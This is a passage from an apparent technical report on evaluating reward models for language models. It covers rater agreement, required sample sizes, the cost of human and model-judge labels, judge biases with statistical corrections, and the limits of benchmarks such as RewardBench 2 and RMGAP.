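Banerjee and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summaries. If raters choose the first and second response equally often, kappa equals 2a − 1. An experimenter who finds a kappa in a published study can therefore roughly estimate how many pairs are needed by dividing the error-free sample size by kappa.

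*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people agree with themselves. Participants compared two chatbot responses to one of their own past questions, where one response drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The other 24 were not all reversals, because a change to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent. Differences of taste between people can't explain these inconsistencies, because each participant was compared only with themselves.

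People were more consistent when they felt strongly. If they had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time, against 59% for "slightly better". This fits the suspicion that labels are least reliable on close pairs. The researchers therefore tested reward models only on the "much better" pairs, where their own model reached an accuracy of 72.8%. If errors are independent and equally likely on all of these pairs, the 74% repeat rate puts the highest possible accuracy at about 85%, so the model is closer to the best possible score than it would be if the ceiling were 100%. But without the close pairs, the test no longer covers the full range of choices a reward model has to make in use.

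The table applies the error model to these figures for A and B, which still differ by three points and disagree on 15% of pairs. The last three columns are calculated from these numbers.

| Labels | Agreement | Random pairs needed | Discordant pairs needed | Highest attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 100% | 1,300 | 195 | 100% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | 80% | 2,200 | 330 | 89% |
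| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, same person | 68% | 3,600 | 540 | 80% |
| Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data | 63% | 5,000 | 750 | 75% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | 60% | 6,500 | 980 | 72% |

### Subsets and long lists of models

Many test sets report a separate score for each subject, based on far fewer cases than the overall score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including 183 in maths and 160 on following precise instructions. In most areas, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest. A model that scores 70% in maths has a standard error of about 3.4 points and a 95% interval of about 63% to 77% (calculated here). Four of the top reward models scored between 69.9% and 70.5% in maths, a difference of about one prompt.

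If two reward models have different results on 15% of the maths prompts, one has to be about eight points better for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time. The overall score is more precise, but less so than 1,865 prompts would suggest, because it is the plain average of the six areas and the small ones count as much as the large ones. If the models differ on 15% of prompts in every area, and all six areas are treated as ordinary accuracy scores, the average is about as informative as 1,290 equally weighted prompts and can detect a difference of about three points (arithmetic). Malik and colleagues list 21 top models, and no two neighbours on that list are more than two points apart. Some of those gaps may be detectable if the models differ on fewer than 15% of prompts, but the order of neighbours is mostly uncertain.

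Rankings of language models have the same weakness. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between five models on four public tests and found that 11 didn't meet the standard of 95% confidence and 80% power. These were all seven comparisons with a gap of two points or less and four of the ten with a gap between two and five points. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, found that about a third of the gaps between adjacent models in another public ranking weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

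That correction is necessary because each comparison could produce a false winner. At 95% confidence, 40 comparisons between equally good models would produce about two false winners on average. A strict correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the required sample, according to Kotawala. Comparing A and B would then require about 2,700 pairs instead of 1,300.

A comparison also needs more labels when its response pairs are related. The formula assumes that pairs are drawn independently, but CheemsBench, the Chinese test set, has about seven usable pairs per prompt. A reward model that misunderstands a prompt may get several of its pairs wrong, so seven pairs from one prompt usually provide less information than seven pairs from different prompts. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage.

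Kotawala describes a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, on which two models were 6.6 points apart. Under the ordinary formula, comparing them required only 432 questions. But most of the gap came from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the whole test contained. When comparing reward models on a fixed budget, labelling one pair from each of many prompts is therefore usually better than labelling many pairs from a few.

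## What human labels cost and how far model judges can replace them

Comparing two good reward models takes about 5,000 labels if raters agree on 63% of pairs. At published prices, those labels cost roughly $500 to $6,500, and a small team can produce them in about two weeks. Almost any organisation that trains language models can therefore afford one comparison in one domain. Cost becomes a serious obstacle when developers want separate results for many subjects and languages, need experts to judge the responses, or have to repeat the comparison every few weeks.

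### The price of one label

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected human labels to train a family of reward models. They estimate that each labelled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. A label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the work took about nine months.

Reading time explains much of the spread in price. At a wage of $15 an hour, 10 seconds of work costs about 4 cents and 5 minutes costs $1.25. The project also kept its labels cheap in ways that a comparison of reward models can't always copy. Annotators prioritized pairs with a clear, objective answer, used search engines and language models to check facts and code, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay. Discordant pairs are probably harder than average, so the upper end of the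 price range seems a safer guide to their cost.

If 20 annotators produced 3,000 labels a week, each made 150, which would take 12.5 hours even at five minutes per label. Judging time alone therefore doesn't explain the weekly output. The annotators also checked and edited a written guideline for each pair, and a full-time team with simpler instructions could probably work faster.

Banerjee and colleagues use a higher price, $1.30 to $1.55 per sample. They divided the amount a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers, at least $60,000, by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples the project produced. Those crowdworkers held whole conversations with a chatbot and tried to get harmful responses from it, which is much more work than reading two responses and choosing one. Banerjee and colleagues present the figure as an estimate of the cost of commissioning similar data, and it covers only wages.

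Buying labels from a specialist company adds costs that don't depend on the number of labels. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, spread over several batches. Buyer and vendor are still working out the instructions during the early batches, and the buyer throws away much of that data. Vendors also favour customers with large budgets and well-known names. A developer who wants only 5,000 labels may therefore have to recruit and train raters directly, and the $500 to $6,500 doesn't include the cost of that work.

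None of these prices covers lawyers, doctors or senior programmers. Liu and colleagues found some prompts that only a specialist could judge, and used language models with search tools on them instead of paying for experts. The price of an expert label depends mostly on the hourly fee and the reading time. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes over two long answers, each label costs $25, and 5,000 labels cost $125,000. (The fee and the time are assumptions chosen for illustration.)

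### What multiplies the bill

The table starts from one comparison and adds requirements one at a time. It assumes the developer wants to detect the same three-point difference separately in every subject and language. All the figures are calculated, and the last column uses a rate of 2,500 labels a week.

| Plan | Judgements | Cost at $0.10 | Cost at $1.30 | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison, one rater per pair | 5,000 | $500 | $6,500 | 2 |
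| Three raters per pair, same precision | 8,000 | $800 | $10,400 | 3 |
| The same in five subjects | 40,000 | $4,000 | $52,000 | 16 |
| The same in three languages | 120,000 | $12,000 | $156,000 | 48 |
| The same for four successive policies | 480,000 | $48,000 | $624,000 | 192 |

The last plan would occupy a team like Liu and colleagues' for almost four years, by which time nobody would be using the reward models. Hiring a larger team could shorten the delay but not remove it, because each new policy has to generate its responses before people can judge them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar problem with evaluation that has to run continuously during training.

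If the reward models disagree on 15% of pairs, labelling only those pairs would cut the number of labels in every row to about 15% of the original. The first comparison would then need 750 labels, costing $75 to $975, and the last plan would need 72,000. This is the cheapest way to make human evaluation practical, although raters would probably take longer on each pair.

Quality control raises the number of judgements further. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set for reward models that handle text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students labelled every pair according to a written criterion, such as a particular user's taste. The researchers discarded 23% of the cases because the criterion was invalid and another 15% because the labels conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs across nine tasks. These figures imply that the students made between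 about 13,000 and 18,000 judgements, or 3.5 to 4.8 for every usable pair, depending on when the researchers discarded the cases. The average task has about 410 usable pairs, too few to detect a three-point difference between two models that disagree on 15% of them.

Expert evaluation is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with expert judgement on business decisions, notes that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers, which would have to be checked statistically against the first group's. As the original experts become unavailable, adding newer models increasingly means rerunning the whole study.

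There is evidently still a market for human comparisons. Arena, which grew out of a public website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, sells such comparisons to businesses. According to Lambert, its revenue reached a rate of about $100 million a year within about eight months of the service's launch.

### How the bill grows with the number of reward models

Comparing N reward models instead of two takes the same number of labels on a shared set of response pairs, apart from the larger sample that many comparisons require. The number of judgements of trained policies grows in proportion to N. Researchers have collected such judgements for nine reward models.

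The number of test cases grows fastest when each pair of reward models gets its own set. N models form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so ten models need 45 sets and 80 models need 3,160. Luo and colleagues use this design with ten cases per set, or 450 cases for their ten reward models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of model judges, notes the same quadratic growth when people or models compare chatbots two at a time.

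| What people judge | 2 reward models | 10 reward models | 80 reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared set of 5,000 response pairs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 500 responses from each trained policy | 1,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 10 separate cases for every two models | 10 | 450 | 31,600 |
| 750 separate cases for every two models | 750 | 33,750 | 2,370,000 |

The number of labels does not have to grow quadratically with the number of reward models, because one response pair can be discordant for many pairs of models. If the experimenter draws the discordant pairs from a shared pool of 5,000, people never have to label more than 5,000, however many models there are. Luo and colleagues instead search a large pool for the cases where each two models disagree most, and these cases usually differ from one pair of models to another.

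Human labels would still have been cheap for their design. Labelling all 450 cases would have cost between $45 and $585, at $0.10 to $1.30 each. Even the largest version they tried, with 100 cases per pair of models, would have cost at most $5,850. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but the price of ordinary human labels doesn't seem to have required it.

### What a model judge costs

A model judge receives a prompt with two responses and returns a preference label. Banerjee and colleagues use a small language model to write a conversation that ends with two responses, and a larger one, Qwen-3-32B, to judge them 32 times with their order shuffled. The majority vote becomes the label. Banerjee and colleagues report that generating and labelling each pair costs $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, at one provider's public prices from July 2026.

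Judging accounts for more than 98% of that cost, because each pair gets 32 votes. A single vote works out to about 0.03 cents for helpfulness and 0.06 cents for summaries. Judging 5,000 pairs this way costs about $50 to $100.

Banerjee and colleagues describe human data as about 130 times as expensive as synthetic data for helpfulness, based on a price of $1.30 per human sample. At Liu and colleagues' lowest price of $0.10, a human label costs only five to ten times as much as a synthetic pair. The advantage of a model judge on easy pairs may therefore be more about speed than money, since a model can label thousands of pairs without waiting for anyone to recruit raters.

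Stronger judges cost more than small open models. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. Liu and colleagues assume 5 cents per label in a sample budget, and their own labels combined repeated answers from several models. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what information a model judge needs, stopped using one of its four commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5, because of the cost.

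### How often model judges agree with people

Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge against the 50 response pairs per task that two of the authors had labelled. The second judge in the last row labelled a much larger set.

| Comparison | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% | 60% |
| First person and judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second person and judge | 76% | 66% |
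| Judge and a second model judge | 84% | 66% |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with each person about as often as the two people agree with each other. The results are consistent with that, but 50 pairs give only rough estimates. The judge could be noticeably worse than a second person on helpfulness, or better on summaries.

The researchers checked gpt-oss-20b, which they used to evaluate the trained policies, but the one-cent labels in the training data come from a different judge, Qwen-3-32B. For that judge, they report only that, on average, 92% of its votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with its own majority vote, and 88% on a summary pair. A judge can give the same wrong answer every time, so these figures don't show how well Qwen-3-32B's labels match people's preferences.

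Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways and measured how often each method reproduced the original label. Model judges working alone matched it on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people working without language models matched it on 81% and 76%. The wider gap on subjective pairs is a problem for evaluating reward models, because developers use reward models mainly for requests that have no single correct answer.

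The judges did much better with human help. Agreement rose to 87% and 77% when people guided the labelling, and to 93% and 84% when the judges also received similar pairs that people had already labelled. Those pairs came from the same collection of verified labels, so the last result may somewhat overstate agreement on new kinds of prompts. The original annotators had used language models as tools, so the reference labels weren't purely human.

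The difference also showed up in training. After eight rounds, reward models scored about 74.5% on a set of benchmarks when trained on data that only models had filtered and corrected, compared with 83% when humans guided that work. Liu and colleagues say fully automatic labelling didn't give satisfactory results, though they couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models on a large scale.

Agreement may be lower in specialised fields. *The LLM-Judge Ceiling* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post summarising other people's studies, reports agreement of 64 to 68% in areas such as dietetics, mental health and law, below the agreement between experts. This second-hand evidence fits Liu and colleagues' results, where the judges were weakest when they had no objective answer to check.

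### Why cheap labels can pick the wrong winner

Model judges have several known biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites studies in which judges favoured their own outputs, longer responses and responses with lists, and in which the order of the options changed the verdict. Newer work still reports such problems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists position bias and sensitivity to the wording of the judge's instructions. *EuroExec* reports that the one frontier model it tested as a judge reproduced, at the first attempt, the biases described in earlier studies.

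An experimenter can easily reduce position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and treating a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. Length bias is harder to reduce because a longer answer is sometimes better. A judge that favours long answers will give a reward model with the same bias credit for its mistakes, as a biased human rater would. Self-preference can have a similar effect if one response in a pair comes from the judge's own model family and only one of the reward models tends to favour that family's style.

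Using several different judges may help. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that relying on a single judge biases the results towards that judge's language and style. But judges trained on similar data may share a bias, and a majority vote will then preserve it.

The Manning edition of Lambert's book gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the noise but not the bias.

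A judge with a small bias can pick the wrong winner even if it agrees with people on 97.75% of pairs. In the earlier comparison of A and B, 15% of pairs were discordant, and people sided with A on 60% of them. If a judge sides with A on only 45% of the discordant pairs, it puts B ahead by 1.5 points. For that to happen, it needs to contradict people on only 15% of the discordant pairs, or 2.25% of all pairs.

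Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that a judge that agrees with the true labels on a share r of cases can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Detecting a three-point lead would require agreement above 98.5%, far above any figure from Banerjee and colleagues or Liu and colleagues.

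They also show that a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge picks the better response in 80 out of 100 pairs. Reward models A and B are both right on those 80, and of the remaining 20, A is right on ten and B on five. On those 20 pairs, the judge's labels count a reward model's correct choices as mistakes and its mistakes as correct. The judge therefore gives A 90 points and B 95, although their true scores are 90 and 85.

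Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but the effect remains. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B to judge ten leading language models on a multiple-choice test, the ranking changed considerably even though the judge's own accuracy was 79%. In another test, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with experts 85% of the time but didn't consistently preserve the order of the best models.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

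An experimenter can measure a judge's bias by having people label some of the same pairs. The method is called prediction-powered inference. The judge labels a large set, people and the judge both label a small one, and the experimenter calculates

corrected score = (average judge score on the large set) + (average of human score minus judge score on the small set)

Here the human score for a pair is 1 if the reward model prefers the same response as the person and 0 if it doesn't. The judge score is calculated the same way, using the judge's label instead of the person's. If both sets are random samples from the target distribution, the corrected score is right on average, however biased the judge is.

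Suppose a model judge labels 10,000 pairs and reward model A matches its label on 74% of them. People and the judge then both label another 500 pairs, and they disagree on 100. A matches the human label on 65 of those and the judge's on 35, so on the 500 pairs its accuracy is (65 − 35)/500, or six points, higher against the human labels than against the judge's. The corrected accuracy is 74% + 6% = 80%.

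The 10,000 judge labels make the judge's average precise, but the correction still depends on the 500 pairs with human labels. The standard error of the corrected score is about 2.0 percentage points. With the 500 human labels alone, it would have been about 1.8 points. Adding the judge labels made the estimate slightly less precise because the gap between people and the judge varies more from pair to pair than the human score does.

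A refined version avoids this by taking a weighted average of the corrected score and the plain human score. The best weight on the corrected score in this example is about 0.39. If A matched people on 79% of the 500 pairs, the final estimate would be 79.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The same precision from human labels alone would take about 620 labels, so the 10,000 judge labels have done the work of about 120 human ones. (All of these figures are calculated from the example.)

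### How much the correction can save

The potential saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the human score and the judge score across pairs. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited judge labels, no unbiased method of this kind can get more precision from n human labels than n/(1 − ρ²) human labels would give alone. In the example ρ² is about 0.20, so the limit is 1.25n human labels.

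Their main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels, because ρ² is then at most one half. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit is higher, and with half as many mistakes the number of labels can fall by at most a factor of four.

In practice the savings were mostly smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on the multiple-choice test and on chatbot comparisons, and found that judges could reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express its uncertainty as a probability increased the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models. The researchers also report that in earlier studies of the method, using a judge rarely helped more than collecting 50% more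 human labels would have.

These experiments used models from 2024. Judges are much stronger today, but reward models have improved too, and the theorem concerns the judge's strength relative to the model under test. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task. This often helps with chatbots, since choosing the better of two essays is easier than writing a good one, but it helps little with reward models because their task is also to choose the better response. A judge can still have an advantage over a reward model if it is larger or has time to reason and search the web.

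That advantage isn't guaranteed. On an internal set of pairs labelled by people, Liu and colleagues' best reward model agreed with the human label 81.2% of the time, GPT-4o 74.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.1%. Using GPT-4o to judge that reward model would reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most about 1.4, whichever pairs GPT-4o got wrong (calculated from Dorner and colleagues' formula). Newer judges may well do better, but the experimenter needs human labels to check.

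Disagreement among people also limits the saving. In the comparison that needed 750 discordant pairs, each human label had about a 24.5% chance of being wrong. Even a judge that always identified the better response couldn't predict which labels would be wrong, so those errors would still add noise to the measured gap between people and the judge. With such a judge, the experimenter would need about 560 human labels instead of 750 (arithmetic). The human labels would be unnecessary if the experimenter knew in advance that the judge was perfect, but the correction can't assume that.

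Methods that make such assumptions can save more. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates accuracy using how often the judge marks correct answers as correct and how often it marks wrong answers as correct. In the example with reward model A, these rates are about 84% and 35%, which together with the judge's average of 74% imply a true accuracy of 80%. But if the experimenter knows only that the second rate is between 30% and 40%, the implied accuracy could be from about 78% to 82%. That range is wider than the three-point lead in the earlier comparison, so the assumptions must be quite precise to determine which of two good models is better.

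Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the price of a human label. At $0.10 per label, halving the 750 labels saves about $38, less than the $50 cost of having a model judge label 5,000 discordant pairs at one cent each. At $1.30 per label the saving is about $490, and at $25 for an expert label it is more than $9,000. The saving would matter most for expert labels, but a judge may be too inaccurate in expert fields to halve the number needed. If it agrees with the experts on only 65% of discordant pairs, and is equally reliable whichever reward model they favor, it saves about 70 of the 750 labels, or roughly $1,700.

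## What a score on a fixed preference dataset leaves out

Published preference datasets let a developer test a new reward model quickly and without buying labels. Testing a model with 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, according to Malik and colleagues. But the score only measures how well the reward model does on that dataset's prompts, responses and labels, and developers want to know how well it will do on their own data.

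### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 work

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024. Its four main sections contain 2,985 response pairs, and nearly all the prompts come from older public tests.

| Section | Pairs | Main sources of prompts | Why one response counts as preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval, MT Bench | A stronger language model wrote it, or it had a much higher rating |
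| Chat Hard | 456 | MT Bench, LLMBar | It had a somewhat higher rating, or it answers the prompt while the other answers a similar one |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer | It refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | PRM800K, HumanEvalPack | It is correct and the other contains a mistake |

In the easiest Chat subset, for example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred response and Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, wrote every rejected one. People verified the pairs, but most of the labels don't come from a person reading two responses and choosing one. Labels that do are mainly in a fifth section, which collects about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets. That section counts half as much as each of the others, so it makes up 11% of the final score.

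RewardBench uses pairwise accuracy. The best open model in 2024 scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9% in Chat and 76.8% in Chat Hard.

RewardBench 2 followed in 2025. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unpublished conversations between real users and chatbots. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with 20 widely used tests and found no overlap.

| Area | Prompts | Source of prompts | How the researchers decided which response is correct |
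|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Real users | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Real users, plus an added constraint | A program checked the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Real users | Majority vote among model answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, a public dataset | GPT-4o applied written rules, then a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Real users | The wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
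| Ties | 102 | The researchers | A check by hand |

In every area except Ties, the reward model has to find the one correct response among four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. A Ties prompt, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several correct answers. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a gap larger than the spread in scores among the correct answers.

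Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 so that no part of it depends on which response a panel of users liked better, because they didn't want the test to favour one group's taste. This makes the labels more reliable, but the score contains almost no information about taste.

### The coverage argument

Luo and colleagues argue that datasets like these can't measure generalisation properly. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

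1. A fixed dataset covers only some of the prompts and behaviour that a reward model will meet.
2. The people who labelled it usually come from particular groups or worked on particular tasks, so their judgements may not match those of people in general.
3. The dataset is public and doesn't change, so developers can fit reward models to it, deliberately or not.
4. Therefore a good score doesn't show that a reward model will judge unfamiliar cases well.

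Overfitting builds up through repeated use, but poor coverage and unrepresentative raters can mislead a developer the first time anyone runs the test. Poor coverage is the more general problem, since unrepresentative raters mainly affect a ninth of the RewardBench score and hardly affect RewardBench 2.

Suppose the cases fall into types, such as maths problems or requests for advice. In the dataset, type k makes up a share w_k of the cases, and the reward model is right on a share a_k of them. In use, the same type makes up a share v_k, and the reward model is right on a share b_k. Then

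expected score on the dataset = Σ w_k · a_k

accuracy in use = Σ v_k · b_k

and the difference between them is

Σ (w_k − v_k) · a_k + Σ v_k · (a_k − b_k)

The left-hand sum is the effect of a different mix of types, and the right-hand sum is the effect of cases of the same type being harder, or written differently, in use. Zhao similarly defines the generalisation gap as the mismatch in prediction quality between the training distribution and the trained policy's responses. A test set often comes from a third distribution.

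A different mix of cases can lower a reward model's accuracy, as in the earlier example of short and long answers, and can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose reward model A scores 90% on a dataset where 5% of the cases are of a type it can only guess at, with 50% accuracy. Its accuracy on the rest must be about 92%. If that type makes up 45% of cases in use, A's accuracy in use is 0.55 × 92% + 0.45 × 50%, or about 73%.

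Suppose reward model B is 88% accurate on both types. It scores two points lower than A on the dataset but 15 points higher in use. If A and B both lost 17 points in use, however, their dataset scores would be too high but would still rank them correctly. For a developer choosing between two reward models, limited coverage only matters if the models' accuracy differs on the cases the dataset leaves out or underrepresents.

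In the same example, a developer who knows the mix of types in use can partly correct the score without any new labels. If the dataset reports accuracy for each type, reweighting the results by that mix gives 73%. The estimate is rough because a dataset of 2,000 pairs would contain only 100 of the difficult type. The 95% interval would run from about 69% to 78% (calculated here).

Reweighting can't help with types that are missing from the dataset. If 20% of the cases in use belong to such types and the reward model is 90% accurate on the others, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Reweighting also can't help if b_k differs from a_k, since the developer hasn't measured b_k.

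### New prompts

One response to the problem is to cover more types of situation. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. The researchers reasoned that people want different things in different situations. For example, a concise answer suits a request for a summary but not necessarily one for creative writing. The dataset has about 3,200 prompts from real users and over 18,000 response pairs, with responses from 14 language models of very different strengths.

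RMB covers many more situations, but its labels come from GPT-4 and so mostly reflect GPT-4's estimate of what people want in them. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features a good response should have, then rated every response on a five-point scale. When people judged a sample of 200 pairs, they agreed with the labels about 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness.

Fixed preference datasets can disagree sharply about which of two reward models is better. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B beats the smaller Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B by 75.8 to 73.1, but on RMB's helpfulness pairs the smaller model wins by 78% to 65%. A developer who looked at only one of these datasets would have had no warning that the order could change. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labels, and it's unclear which of these causes the reversal.

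Experiments that change only the prompts tend to show smaller effects. In the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues, translating the prompts lowered accuracy by only two points. The reward model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own choice, also stayed reasonably close to its accuracy. The average gap between them was 14.5 percentage points on the English originals and 10.8 with translated prompts.

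The small drop may not be reassuring, because this reward model's scores seem to have depended little on the prompt to begin with. A small drop is a good sign only if the right answer stays the same when the prompt changes.

Rewording a request is a milder and more realistic change. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave reward models the same four responses with three phrasings of each request. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model with the best pairwise accuracy, ranked the responses the same way for all three phrasings in only 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose language model that had to write out a full ranking, did so in 16%.

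The measure is strict because it counts swapping the two worst responses as a failure, even though the swap wouldn't change best-of-n selection. Rewording the prompts may also leave average accuracy unchanged, if a reward model gets as many cases newly right as newly wrong. Testing one phrasing per prompt then adds noise to the score but doesn't bias it. A developer can reduce the noise by including more prompts, or several phrasings of each.

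### Responses from a policy that has changed

Translated responses hurt the accuracy of LeVine and colleagues' reward model more than translated prompts did, and raised the mismatch between confidence and accuracy to 20 points. In another test, the researchers replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. Small changes lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, its confidence dropped too. A policy's writing probably drifts gradually, so anyone training one may at first get little warning from the reward model's confidence.

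LeVine and colleagues tried to detect the shift from the two scores in each pair. Given a random pair of translated responses and a random English pair, their detector would pick out the translated one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When only the prompts were translated, the figure was 63%. Those rates are too low to rely on for individual cases, but might be enough to notice that a large batch of responses had changed.

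A fixed dataset can't reflect these changes, because its labels belong to particular responses from language models that were available when it was built. Malik and colleagues had trouble finding bad responses for their Safety area because most recent models already behaved correctly. They had to include weaker models and use instructions to make others misbehave. A reward model can earn points on such cases by catching mistakes that a current policy rarely makes.

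Reward models may also spot deliberate mistakes more easily than natural ones. For the Factuality area, Malik and colleagues compared wrong answers that models gave on their own with wrong answers they had asked the models to write. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural errors. The final dataset uses both kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few prompts, and a little over half of its cases have errors made on request. During training, all of a policy's factual errors are natural, so the Factuality score probably overstates how many of them a reward model would catch.

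A reward model can also learn to recognise the source of a response. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times, each time on a different subset of a preference dataset, so that each response pair was included in 20 of the training runs and left out of five. They did this for two datasets, including PRISM, which has 57,900 pairs with responses from 21 language models. They then examined which features of a pair predicted whether the reward model would judge it correctly.

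In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the responses. The reward model had learned that people usually prefer certain models' answers. When someone had preferred the usually weaker model's answer, it did somewhat worse on pairs in its training data and much worse on new pairs. These are statistical associations for a reward model with only a billion parameters, though a smaller version of the experiment with a larger model gave similar results.

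This shortcut works well on a pair such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, but it's useless in reinforcement learning, where every response to a prompt comes from the same policy. In the formula, a_k is then higher than b_k even though the prompts may be identical. The precise-instructions area of RewardBench 2 avoids the problem by taking all four responses to a prompt from one language model. It also has the lowest scores, mostly between 35% and 66% for the leading models, but the difficulty of the constraints may be enough to explain them.

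Malik and colleagues found a related but slight bias in reward models. On 977 prompts, reward models tended to rank responses from the language model they were built on higher than other reward models did. A dataset with responses from only one or two model families could therefore favour reward models built on those families, which is one reason Malik and colleagues used 20 language models.

### Other people and other preferences

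RewardBench and RewardBench 2 assume that each prompt has a response that is better for everyone, or a set of equally good ones. This is reasonable for a maths problem, but less so for a request to explain armed robbery, where a lawyer and a teenager need different answers.

RMGAP tests whether reward models can adapt to such differences. Zhou and Li took prompts from public datasets and had language models write four responses to each, in clearly different styles that vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organisation. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each response to make that response the best of the four. For example, in a set about armed robbery, the short formal response best fits a request for a precise legal definition, and the long casual one best fits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Other language models checked the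 results, and people inspected a random 20% of them. The benchmark contains 1,097 sets of four responses.

Under this design, a reward model that judges general quality well but ignores the prompt does no better than guessing. It ranks the four responses in the same order for every prompt. Each response is the right answer to exactly one of the four prompts, so the model picks the right one 25% of the time. Each pair of responses also appears twice with opposite labels, so its pairwise accuracy is exactly 50%.

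Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%. Qwen3-235B had the best accuracy at picking one response from four, at 49.27%. Four of the 24 are also on Malik and colleagues' list of top performers.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP, one of four | RMGAP, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 46.6% | 68.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 49.2% | 70.0% |
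| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 64.7% |

The first two columns of scores use the same format, with one right answer in four, except in the Ties area. The reward models score 29 to 38 points lower on RMGAP than on RewardBench 2, and the top two swap ranks. A high score on RewardBench 2 does not guarantee that a reward model will favour the kind of answer a user has asked for.

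How much a low score on RMGAP matters depends on how high a score is possible. Language models wrote all its prompts and responses, and some of the responses marked wrong may suit the prompt nearly as well as the right one, so even a careful person might score well below 100%. Zhou and Li acknowledge that human-written requests could produce a different ranking of the reward models, and that they left out cultural background and languages other than English.

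RMGAP also covers only preferences that the prompt reveals. If a lawyer and a teenager both type "What is armed robbery?", a reward model scores each response the same for both, and at least one of them may get an answer that doesn't suit them. Zhao suggests using several preference models in such cases.

In their other dataset, Community, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward model did noticeably worse on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education than on new pairs from others. These people's English and choice of topics were similar to everyone else's. But nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had added to include more people with less education. Without that round, the dataset would have had very few pairs that could reveal the problem.

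### Does the dataset have to change?

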